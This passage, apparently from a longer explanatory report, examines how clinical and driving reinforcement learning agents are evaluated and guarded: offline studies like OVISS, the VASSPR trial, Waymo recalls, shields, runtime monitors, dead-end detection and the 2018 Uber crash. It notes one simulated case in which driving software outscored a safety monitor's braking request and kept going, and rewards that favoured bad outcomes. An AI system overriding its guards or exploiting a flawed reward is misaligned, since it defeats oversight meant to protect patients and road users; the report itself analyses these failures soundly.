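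Dividing patient records into regular time blocks of any length can hide a fault in an agent. Nurses and doctors act at irregular times, and *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found in a simulated trial that agents trained on a fixed schedule adapt poorly when decisions come at other intervals. Testing such an agent on records cut into the same blocks cannot detect this, because the blocks remove the irregular timing from the test data too. The paper warns that the resulting optimistic scores could be used to justify a clinical trial too early.

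### VentPilot

VentPilot uses offline reinforcement learning to recommend ventilator settings, taking intensive-care doctors' preferences into account. Lee and colleagues, from Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic and two New York institutions, published the VentPilot study on 1 October 2026. The critical-care researcher Azra Bihorac discusses the results in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026).

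The team developed VentPilot using data from 3,002 adults, then tested it on the records of 283 others in Seoul and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. In Seoul, patients whose treatment was closer to VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days (usually defined as the days, out of 28, on which a patient is alive and breathing without a machine). At the Mayo Clinic the difference was 3.1 days. The team weighted patients in this comparison to adjust for recorded differences between them. They also ran a separate fitted Q-evaluation, which favoured VentPilot over the doctors.

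The association also held at a hospital in another country, so it is less likely to be an accident of one hospital's records. Some patients received care resembling VentPilot's advice and did well, but this does not show that the advice helped them. Nonalgorithmic gives another explanation, that agreement may be more common in patients who were easier to manage. A patient who is recovering smoothly needs few changes to the ventilator settings, so the doctor and the agent have little to disagree about, and that patient also comes off the ventilator early. Weighting can correct for this only as far as the records capture how well the patient was doing.

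No patient was treated on VentPilot's advice, so the study cannot show what would happen if doctors followed it. An average of this kind also could not reveal a rare harm. If the agent's settings killed one patient in 333, about three of the 1,011 Mayo patients would die, and the average would fall by less than a tenth of a day. Lee and colleagues call for further clinical evaluation of safety, usability and impact.

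### What each remedy gives up

The most direct remedy is to keep the agent close to what doctors do. Gottesman and colleagues recommend considering only treatments with enough data behind them, and say the realistic goal is to help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments". An agent limited in this way cannot discover a good treatment that nobody has tried, and it may repeat mistakes that doctors commonly make.

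Gottesman and colleagues also suggest policies that can recommend several doses in the same state, so that more records count toward the estimate. Suppose an agent follows its own preferred dose half the time and otherwise chooses as doctors do. If doctors choose that preferred dose half the time, a recorded decision that matches it has a weight of 1.5 and any other has a weight of 0.5, so every patient's record still counts. After ten decisions, 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 107, compared with about one for the agent alone. But the estimate now describes the mixture, so if the agent's own doses are harmful, it will understate the harm.

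The agent could instead stay silent, or display a warning, when the records contain too few similar patients who received the dose. This would stop many of the worst recommendations, but it would also withdraw the agent's help from unusual and very sick patients, for whom doctors may want it most. The threshold is also never high enough to rule out rare harms. Ruling out a risk of immediate death above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 uses of the dose without such a death, in patients who are really alike. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* notes that its patient groups are mixed and that some combinations of group and treatment have little data.

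Pessimistic methods judge each dose by a cautious estimate of its success rate instead of the best guess. If the usual dose saved 500 of 1,000 patients, its true success rate is probably at least 47 per cent. If a rare dose saved three of four, its true rate could be as low as 25 per cent, so a pessimistic agent chooses the usual dose. Some training algorithms achieve a similar effect by lowering the value of any dose that is scarce in the records. The agent will also reject a rare dose that really does save 75 per cent of patients until doctors have used it more. Pessimism about chance also does not correct for confounding. In the example of the mottled skin, the records show excellent results for 80 patients given the harmful low dose, so a pessimistic agent could still choose it.

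Finally, experts can review the cases where the agent and the doctor disagree. They can't read 250,000 decisions, so they need a way to choose which ones to review. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* describes one method that picks the moments that most influence the off-policy estimate, and another that picks whole stays that may explain the agent's behaviour. Reviewers may find that a patient was dying, or that a high-weight record contains a typing error. They may also reject a sound recommendation because it is unfamiliar.

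In a more ambitious version, described in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023), experts annotate the records with estimates of what would have happened after treatments the patient did not receive. The method divides the weight at each step between the real treatment and the annotated ones. Adding the annotations as separate patient stays would distort how often later states appear, because each annotation stops at the decision it concerns.

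The main sepsis experiments used simulated patients and assumed an annotation for every treatment that was not given. The simulator has 1,440 states, and *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which uses a version of the same size, calls it "crudely modeled after the physiology of patients with sepsis". An agent with 25 possible doses would need 24 annotations for each decision, or 312 for an average stay of 13 decisions. The experts, too, would be guessing about doses that doctors never give.

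## Tests on patients and evidence from public roads

A randomised trial assigns treatments to patients by chance, so the groups are alike on average even in ways that nobody records. This avoids the confounding that weakens studies of hospital records. Trials of reinforcement learning agents are still few and small. But a large trial has now tested a simple rule for starting vasopressin, a drug for which researchers had already trained an agent. Driving agents have no comparable trials, but Waymo's taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads.

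### A learned rule for vasopressin

In septic shock, blood pressure falls so low that vital organs get too little blood. Doctors first give norepinephrine. If that does not raise the pressure enough, international guidelines suggest adding vasopressin, a hormone. The guidelines do not define an evidence-based dose of norepinephrine at which to add vasopressin, and practice varies widely.

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), trained a reinforcement learning agent to decide when to start vasopressin. The study used the records of 14,453 patients. The agent learned offline from 3,608 of them, treated at five Californian hospitals. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, it used measurements such as blood pressure, lactate and the current norepinephrine dose to decide whether to start the drug. It did not choose a dose or decide when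 to stop. The team then compared its recommendations with what doctors had done for 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point | 0.37 µg/kg/min | 0.20 µg/kg/min |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median lactate at that point | 3.6 mmol/L | 2.5 mmol/L |

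The biggest difference is in the first row. The rule would have started vasopressin in at least 5,698 patients whose doctors never gave it, more than half of the total.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared, hour by hour, patients whose doctors followed the rule with patients whose doctors did not. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41 per cent of these patients died, and an odds ratio of 0.81 would lower that to roughly 36 per cent.

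That would be a large effect for this drug. *ABC'S of AI* compares it with the combined result of randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). The guide advises caution about the OVISS result, but adds that some earlier analyses support the idea that timing matters.

### How firm the OVISS result was

The finding of lower mortality depended on the researchers' analysis choices. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they weighted every part of the reward equally. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, which gives later hours less weight, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its interval included 1, meaning no effect.

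The reward itself is open to question. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a critical-care website, the agent gained 1 point for each hour a patient survived and lost 20 for a death. It also gained 3 points when organ failure improved and 1 point each for better lactate, better blood pressure and a lower norepinephrine dose. The review notes that the agent earns the same from survival when a patient leaves intensive care after 24 hours as when one dies after 44. By the same arithmetic, it earns 80 points when a patient dies after 100 hours, more than three times what it earns for the patient who leaves after 24. This resembles the driving rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked.

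The reward also has no separate penalty for the side effects of vasopressin, which can cut off blood flow to the fingers or the gut. If the drug caused one serious complication in every 100 patients, following the rule's extra recommendations would have caused about 57 complications in the external records. The agent would have learned to avoid these complications only if they led to death or affected the few measurements in its reward.

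The Bottom Line raises a further concern about the training method, fitted Q-iteration, which uses the same kind of value estimate as fitted Q-evaluation. This method can select an action that doctors never took in a given state, and training did not penalise the OVISS agent for doing so. This is less dangerous with only two possible actions than it would be for an agent choosing among 25 doses. But the agent often disagreed with doctors. Among 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the agent also recommended it, only 338 (14 per cent) started it in the hour the agent would have chosen.

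Kalimouttou and colleagues tested for confounding in several ways. In one test, they checked whether matching the learned rule predicted if a patient died in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour. It did not, but this test could not have detected confounding by unrecorded severity, because severity would not affect which kind of hour a patient died in. In a more informative test, they replaced the learned rule with an arbitrary rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began, and found no benefit from matching it. This makes it less likely that matching just any rule would have looked beneficial.

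A much smaller study, however, found an even larger apparent benefit than OVISS did, for following a protocol that had not been optimised by machine learning. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) followed 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. About 31 per cent of patients died when doctors followed the protocol, compared with 53 per cent when they did not, and the difference remained after adjustment for recorded severity. de Nadal warns that confounding could explain the difference, as it could for VentPilot.

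The same study contains a possible sign of harm. Among the patients whose doctors departed from the protocol, 19 received vasopressin too early by the protocol's standard, and 9 developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Among 38 whose doctors withheld the drug although the dose had passed 0.25, 5 developed it. These groups are tiny, and the doctors may have started early because they were worried about those 19 patients. But such a side effect would matter more with an agent that recommends the drug earlier and to many more people.

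### The randomised trial

Kalimouttou and colleagues called for randomised trials before anyone used their rule at the bedside. When their paper appeared in March 2025, the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial (VASSPR) was already testing vasopressin timing at 13 Intermountain Health hospitals in Utah and Idaho. That trial did not involve reinforcement learning.

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial comparing two thresholds for starting vasopressin: when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, or when it reached 0.4. Each hospital began with a randomly assigned threshold and switched to the other every month until the trial ended. Patients kept the threshold in use when their treatment began. Nurses started a fixed dose once the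 patient reached the threshold on the order, but doctors could choose another threshold or leave the drug out.

Switching monthly let each hospital serve as its own comparison. A hospital with sicker patients or better nursing contributed both kinds of month, and both kinds occurred in winter and summer. The trial also enrolled every adult who received vasopressors for septic shock at these hospitals, so its patients resembled those doctors see in practice.

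The trial enrolled 3,959 adults between February 2024 and July 2025, according to Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026). After 28 days, survival, time in hospital and other measures of recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports no benefit from earlier treatment. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly to supply the body, was slightly more common with earlier treatment, but the investigators found that this did not significantly affect the outcomes that matter to patients. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse.

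### What the trial refutes

A critical-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* interpreted OVISS as showing that patients do better when doctors start vasopressin earlier, at much lower norepinephrine doses. VASSPR is strong evidence against a large benefit from this earlier start. If an earlier start alone had explained the OVISS result, a trial of VASSPR's size would probably have shown some sign of it.

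But the trial did not test the learned rule, and neither of the two strategies it compared closely resembles that rule. In a quarter of the cases where the rule recommended vasopressin, the norepinephrine dose was below 0.08, lower than the trial's early threshold. In another quarter it was above 0.45, higher than the late threshold. The agent also took account of lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began. If starting vasopressin early helps some patients and harms others, the agent could in principle have recommended it early only for those it helps, while a trial that compares two fixed thresholds would find little difference on average.

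The trial could also have missed a moderate benefit. Peltan and colleagues designed it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0 to 27.6 per cent with about 2,050 patients, and it enrolled almost twice that many. They expected only 70 per cent of patients to reach a dose of 0.1, and the choice of strategy could not affect the rest. If early vasopressin lowered mortality by 5 percentage points among those it could affect, which is about the size of the effect in OVISS, mortality over the whole group would fall by 3.5 points. A simple calculation that ignores differences between hospitals gives the trial, at its final size, about a two-in-three chance of detecting that fall. Doctors who departed from the assigned strategy would have reduced that chance further.

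The learned rule could still be useful, but the trial weakened the case for it. Its supporters can no longer argue that it should work because earlier treatment helps in general. They need to show that the agent chooses the right patients. The records alone are poor evidence for this because the result changed with the length of the time step and the weights in the reward.

A trial of the rule could borrow the VASSPR design. Hospitals would switch the agent on and off each month, and doctors could reject its advice. The Bottom Line is enthusiastic about testing a reinforcement learning agent on patients if a person checks that its decisions are not dangerous. It also notes the practical difficulty that this agent decides only when to start vasopressin, while doctors are changing fluids and other drugs at the same time.

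### Trials of the agents themselves

A few researchers have tested reinforcement learning agents on patients. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used an agent to set insulin doses for 16 people with type 2 diabetes. The patients' average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The study had no control group, so closer attention in hospital may have caused part of that fall.

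The main danger of insulin is a severe fall in blood glucose, which can cause seizures or death. Even if none of 16 patients has such a fall, the true risk could be as high as 17 per cent. The trial was a reasonable first step for an agent that had previously dosed only simulated patients, but a trial this small can rule out only very common harms.

In the REINFORCE trial, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 60 people with diabetes to a control group or to text messages chosen by a reinforcement learning agent. The agent learned which kinds of message led each person to take their medicine, and adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher in the agent's group. The trial is better evidence of benefit than the insulin study because it had a control group. A badly chosen text message rarely hurts anyone, so the agent could safely learn by trying different messages on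 real patients, unlike an agent that doses vasopressors.

These trials are far too small to find an error as rare as policy B's one lethal dose in 10,000 decisions. A trial as large as VASSPR would also fail to find it by counting deaths. If half of the 3,959 patients followed policy B, its lethal doses would kill about six of them. Around 600 patients in that half would die anyway, and chance alone would typically make the number of deaths in the two halves differ by about 29.

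Researchers could easily find the error in the same trial if they also checked each dose against a written limit. The agent would make about 59,000 decisions for those patients over five-day stays, and would recommend the lethal dose in about six of them. A program could flag each of these doses on the day the agent recommended it.

### Reinforcement learning in deployed vehicles

Companies that build driving software usually start by training a policy to imitate recordings of human drivers. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) at Waymo and Google explained that these recordings contain few examples of how to get out of trouble, because good drivers seldom get into it. They trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving, combining imitation with reinforcement learning that used simple rewards for safe driving. In the most difficult scenarios, this policy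 had over 38 per cent fewer failures than one trained by imitation alone.

Reinforcement learning therefore supplements imitation and helps mainly in dangerous situations. But the tests took place in simulation, and the paper does not establish that this policy drives Waymo's taxis. A deployed car also relies on many other software components, so a crash alone is not enough to identify which part was responsible.

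### Crash rates

Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles through June 2026, the human rate given earlier would have produced about 57 crashes with serious injury or death, while Waymo's own rounded rate corresponds to about three. Chance cannot explain a gap that wide. The human benchmark may be too high, for example because the human drivers faced more dangerous roads or weather, but it would have to be too high by a very large factor to account for the whole difference.

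Human drivers would have had only two or three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence about whether the taxis prevent half of deaths or nearly all of them. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a 7 per cent chance of no deaths, a fleet half as deadly 26 per cent, and one a tenth as deadly 76 per cent. A fleet with far fewer serious injuries probably also has fewer deaths, but the two need not fall by the same proportion, because a rare failure at motorway speed could kill several people and barely change the injury rate.

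These totals also combine many versions of the software. If a recent update introduced a fault, hundreds of millions of earlier miles would hide it.

### School buses, closed lanes and hand signals

Some dangerous actions almost never end in a crash, so crash rates do not reveal them. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's taxis had illegally passed such buses 19 times. At least five of these incidents happened after Waymo said it had changed the software. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. For a driverless car, a recall usually means a software update.

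No child was hurt, and these drives look the same as perfect ones in the crash statistics. Checking video against the requirement to stop for school buses exposed the fault after a few events. Similarly, checking doses against a limit exposes faults after fewer events than counting deaths does.

In November 2026, almost a year after the recall, federal regulators opened a query into whether the fix had worked. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, all with the current software, to show with 95 per cent confidence that its taxis pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses. A large fleet can collect these quickly during term time. The company could also replay the recorded violations in simulation, which would show whether the update corrects those cases but not whether it has created others.

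Two recalls in 2026 involved similar situations, one over closed freeway ramps and the other over the hand signals of police officers directing traffic. In all three cases, a stop arm, a closure or an officer's signal temporarily overrides the usual rules of the road. An agent may have driven past the same ramp thousands of times when it was open and learned each time that entering was safe.

The recalls do not show that reinforcement learning caused these faults. It could produce such faults, for instance if a simulator contained too few closed ramps or the reward favoured steady progress. But the car would have behaved the same way if the camera software had missed the sign or a programmer had written a rule badly. The recalls are evidence about how complete driving systems fail. To find out whether the learned policy is at fault, a developer would have to give it a correct description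 of the scene and see what it does.

### Detecting and correcting a fault

A randomised trial can reveal harms that no one listed in advance, but only if it enrols very many patients. A trial large enough to detect policy B's extra deaths would take about 300 years at the rate VASSPR enrolled patients.

A monitored fleet has no control group, but it records nearly everything. Engineers can watch the moments before a violation and rerun them with different software. This advantage is greatest when outsiders can also see the error. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations, and the school district pressed the company to act. A patient's family would have no similar way to see that a dose was twice what it should have been.

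The speed of correction also differs between driving and medicine. The recall over closed freeway ramps was public within three months of the first incident. The first VASSPR patient enrolled in February 2024, and the results came out in October 2026. A hospital that adopted the OVISS rule when it was published would have waited 19 months to learn that giving vasopressin earlier, at least by a fixed threshold, does not save lives. The trial's independent safety board examined the data every six months and could have recommended stopping early, but only for a harm large enough to detect among hundreds of very sick patients.

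A hospital could update a dosing agent as quickly as Waymo updates a car, but it is hard to notice a fault and then show that the update fixed it. VASSPR could measure the effect of its two thresholds because they stayed the same for 18 months. If a company changed its agent every few weeks during a trial, the result would reflect a mixture of versions, most of which would never be used on patients again.

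## Guards that block harmful actions during use

Neither testing nor proof can remove every rare error from an agent before use, so developers also add guards that act while it runs. A guard may be a shield, a monitor that warns of an approaching failure, or a person who can overrule the agent. It helps only if it detects the error in time, and it can cause harm by blocking a correct action.

### How a shield works

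At each step the agent proposes an action, and the shield checks whether that action belongs to the safe set for the current state. If it does, the shield passes it on unchanged. If not, the shield replaces it with a safe one. If π(s) is the agent's proposal in state s, Safe(s) is the set of safe actions, and g(s) is a backup action, the action carried out is

π(s) if π(s) is in Safe(s), and g(s) otherwise

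Gross used a shield of this form in training the sepsis policy.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 52 metres away. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The agent makes a decision every half second, and an action is safe if the car could still stop in time half a second later. The agent proposes to hold its speed. This would leave 42 metres, so the shield allows the action. At the next decision the agent proposes to hold its speed again, which would leave only 32 metres. The shield brakes instead, and the car stops 2 metres short of the lorry.

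The shield has to act while the lorry is still 42 metres away. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before it reaches the edge. The paper's program works out the safe actions in advance from a written requirement and a simplified model of the environment. It treats the problem as a game against an opponent who always picks the worst outcome the model allows. The program first removes every state that breaks the requirement. It then removes every state from which the opponent could force the game into a removed state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. An action is safe if it can lead only to the remaining states.

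One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues also shielded a reinforcement learning agent that drove a simulated car around a block. The agent controlled the car's direction but not its speed, so the shield corrected only the steering. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

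An agent that trains behind a shield can come to depend on it. If the agent receives the ordinary reward when the shield replaces its action, its training doesn't teach it that its own choice was dangerous. Even if it receives a penalty instead, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### What still needs a proof

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) explains how a shield can make a huge neural network safe without anyone analysing the network. The shield needs a set of states φ and a simple backup policy g. Every trajectory must start in φ, φ must contain no unsafe state, and g must keep the system in φ under any environment behaviour the model allows. The shield accepts the network's action only if every state that could follow is in φ, and otherwise uses g.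 In the lorry example, φ contains every state in which the car can still stop in time, and g is braking.

This proof does not involve the network, so the network can be any size and a developer can retrain it without repeating the proof. This is an advantage over statistical testing, which has to start again after each update. However, Anderson and colleagues point out that a fixed shield can restrict an agent more than necessary. Their program updates the shield during training and limits it to simple formulas that a verifier can check quickly.

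Someone still has to supply the safe set, the backup policy and the worst-case model. Some developers train a second neural network to represent the safe set, but that network needs verifying too. Marzari and colleagues write that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". They add that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly on small problems with discrete states. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model and computes the shield automatically, but its demonstrations are grid worlds in which an agent avoids lava or a pursuer. For driving, the safe-distance rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can serve as a shield.

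A guard can also reduce the amount of testing. Popov and colleagues note that it may be very hard to demonstrate a failure probability of one in a million for something as complex as a driving policy, so several researchers propose adding a safety monitor. By the rule of three, a direct demonstration would take about 3 million decisions without a failure. But if the agent errs at most once in 10,000 decisions and the guard misses at most one in 100 of those errors, the two together also fail at most once in a million decisions. Testing them separately would take about 30,000 decisions by the agent without an error and 300 dangerous proposals, all of which the guard catches, though the overall confidence would be slightly lower. Those 300 proposals must resemble the agent's real errors. If a faulty sensor misleads both the agent and the guard, for example, the guard may miss the errors that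 the sensor causes.

### When the sensed state is wrong

A shield checks the state that the sensors report. If the lorry is 5 metres closer than the sensors indicate, the shield in the example starts braking at 37 metres instead of 42, and the car hits the lorry at about 20 km/h. If the measured distance is correct but the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it hits the lorry at about 55 km/h.

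A developer can allow for small errors by subtracting the largest expected error from every measured distance, but the car will then brake earlier and more often. A margin doesn't help if the sensors miss the lorry altogether. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues explicitly covers only environments that behave as the model allows. If the supply pipe delivered 3 litres a second, the tank could overflow even if the shield followed its rules perfectly. The shield could at least detect that the water was rising faster than the model allows and warn an operator that its guarantee no longer holds.

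A guard also needs to be able to override the agent it monitors. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated drive in which animals cross the road. A monitor based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requested braking, but the driving software treated the request as one more candidate plan and scored its original plan higher. It kept going and braked too late to prevent collisions. A guard that enforced a stop avoided them. This is only one scene, and in another, with a pedestrian in the lane, the same monitor prevented a collision.

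### Medical dead ends

No one can compute a safe set for sepsis treatment in the same way without a reliable model of the disease. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) instead uses patient records to estimate which treatments to avoid. It defines a dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does next.

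Here reinforcement learning builds the guard. A network learns from a reward of −1 for a death and 0 for everything else. Its value for treatment a in state s, Q(s, a), estimates the probability of death if the patient receives that treatment now and the best possible treatment afterwards, with a minus sign in front. The guard then caps the probability with which a policy may choose the treatment:

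π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a)

If the estimated risk is 0.8, Q is −0.8 and the policy may choose the treatment at most 20 per cent of the time. A treatment certain to end in death has a cap of zero, so a correct estimate would block policy B's lethal dose completely.

The cap limits the probability of choosing a dangerous treatment, but doesn't block the treatment unless it is certain to kill. The cap suits only policies that choose partly at random. An agent that always gives the same dose in the same state chooses it with probability 1, so any estimated risk above zero would forbid that dose. For the sickest patients, the caps can be impossible to obey. If each of 25 treatments carries a risk above 96 per cent, each has a permitted probability below 0.04, so together they add up to less than 1.

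Fatemi and colleagues used the method to flag past decisions by doctors in the records of 19,611 sepsis patients, not to block treatments. They tested it on 2,942 of these patients, 282 of whom had died. The red-flag thresholds were an estimated risk of death above 25 per cent and, from a second network, an estimated chance of recovery below 75 per cent. At 24 hours before death, the method red-flagged more than 12 per cent of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent. At 48 hours before death, it identified 2.7 per cent of these patients as being in a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent.

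Because most patients survive, a large share of the flags can be wrong even at these low false-positive rates. If the 48-hour rates held for the whole test group, the method would have flagged about eight patients who died and five who survived as being in a dead end. Treating the flags as final would have meant giving up on the five survivors. Fatemi and colleagues warn that no one should use the flags alone to refuse treatment. The flags look more useful as an early warning, because the estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag. The doctors' choices at that point also scored worse than the five best-rated treatments.

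Those ratings are learned from the same kind of records as the treatment agents, so they can be wrong in the same way. In the earlier example of patients with mottled skin, recorded mortality was 40 per cent on the high dose and 10 per cent on the low dose. The dead-end method would therefore cap the probability of choosing the high dose at 0.6 and the low dose at 0.9, although the high dose was right for the patients who received it.

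Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that their networks probably extrapolate to treatments with little data. Networks of this type also tend to overestimate how well treatments will turn out, so the guard raises fewer false alarms but misses more dangerous treatments. The team did not test the method at a second hospital or ask clinicians to review the treatments it advised against. The team also counted some patients as dead from the moment their life support ended, so a few apparent dead ends may reflect a decision to stop treatment.

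### Monitors that predict a failure

A runtime monitor estimates whether a failure is coming without working out which actions are safe. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained one for Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system that is not a reinforcement learning agent. The monitor uses outputs from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control to estimate whether a collision will happen within three seconds. The team set its threshold to give false alarms in about 5 per cent of safe frames, where a frame is one moment of a simulated drive.

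| | Motorway with cars cutting in | Unprotected junction |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous frames that the monitor caught | 47% | 76% |
| Flagged frames that were really dangerous | 20% | 56% |
| Dangerous frames that a safe-distance rule caught | 32% | 27% |

The safe-distance rule, a version of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety with adjustable margins, used the positions that Apollo perceived. Errors in those positions may partly explain the rule's poor result.

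Even the learned monitor would raise too many false alarms at this setting to be usable as an automatic brake. At ten frames a second, a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe frames means one every two seconds on average. A quarter of the simulated motorway drives ended in a collision. Collisions are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so a far smaller share of the alarms there would be real. When Cheng and colleagues aimed for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the monitor caught only 18 per cent of dangerous frames on the motorway and 54 per cent at the junction.

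Requiring several warnings in a row filters out brief false alarms, but also some real warnings. On the motorway, the monitor gave at least one warning before 81 per cent of collisions, but ten in a row before only 35 per cent. When three in a row were required, warnings came an average of 2.3 seconds before impact. A car travelling at 30 metres per second would then be 69 metres from a stationary obstacle, but would need 90 metres to stop at the braking rate used above. It would still crash, but at about half its original speed.

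A monitor needs testing as much as the agent does. Cheng and colleagues searched for simulated drives on which their monitor was wrong, then retrained it on the results. The detection rate rose from 47 to 54 per cent on the motorway and from 76 to 78 per cent at the junction, with the target false-alarm rate unchanged.

Monitors can do better on simpler tasks. *OGAM* (2026) tracks whether a robot's control policy is attending to the right object. It stopped 87 to 100 per cent of failing runs and only 3 to 5 per cent of successful ones. In most of the failures it did not catch, the policy attended to the right object but the robot physically missed it, which this kind of monitor cannot detect.

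### Doctors as guards

Most proposed treatment agents would only advise a doctor, who makes the final decision. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested how well this works. They placed 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six sepsis patients, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, and then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so no reinforcement learning agent was involved. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

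The doctors would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations if a machine had been about to carry them out. This rises to 92 per cent if we include the cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse argued for the machine's advice, and two junior doctors gave in.

If doctors stopped 83 per cent of policy B's lethal doses, it would kill about one patient in 2,000 instead of one in 333. But the simulation probably overstates how well doctors would do in practice. A third of the advice was unsafe, the errors were extreme, and the doctors had no competing work. They also chose their own dose before seeing the advice, as Jia and colleagues recommend. With policy B, a doctor would see thousands of reasonable doses before the first lethal one. A doctor who kept rejecting 29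 per cent of safe advice would turn down about 2,900 good recommendations for every lethal dose the policy recommended.

Explanations may not help doctors much in catching unsafe advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of 19 doctors from the same simulation. The doctors looked more often at unsafe advice than at safe advice, but did not look significantly more often at the explanations beside it. The sample was too small to rule out a difference.

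Doctors can also improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), 228 American critical-care doctors made six difficult decisions with help from an imperfect AI system. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent if they had always followed the advice. The recommendations may have prompted them to think again. Because the advice was wrong in most of these cases, the experiment shows that doctors can correct frequent errors but not whether they would notice a rare one.

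### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the automated system failed. The crash shows what can happen to this safeguard when errors are rare and the person has little to do, regardless of how the driving software was developed.

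According to the US accident investigators' report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 miles per hour, or about 20 metres per second, the car was then more than 110 metres away, almost three times the stopping distance in the lorry example. But the system never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that each time the system changed its classification, it treated her as a new object and lost the record of her movement. A shield using that information would have checked the car's actions against the wrong state.

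The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a familiar route. The safety driver was looking down towards a mobile phone until about one second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It called the driver's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from supervising a machine that usually works.

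The Uber crash shows that adding guards doesn't help if each one depends on another, although a single crash cannot show how often safety drivers stop paying attention. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, and Uber's system did not brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, because the design relied on the driver to intervene. The NTSB also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against complacency. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving.

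### The cost of blocking

Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression" to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, and it held back the brakes in the last second before the impact, when hard braking could still have reduced the force, according to IEEE Spectrum. Unneeded stops are dangerous, since a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may cause a crash behind it, but a developer who suppresses them will also suppress some necessary stops.

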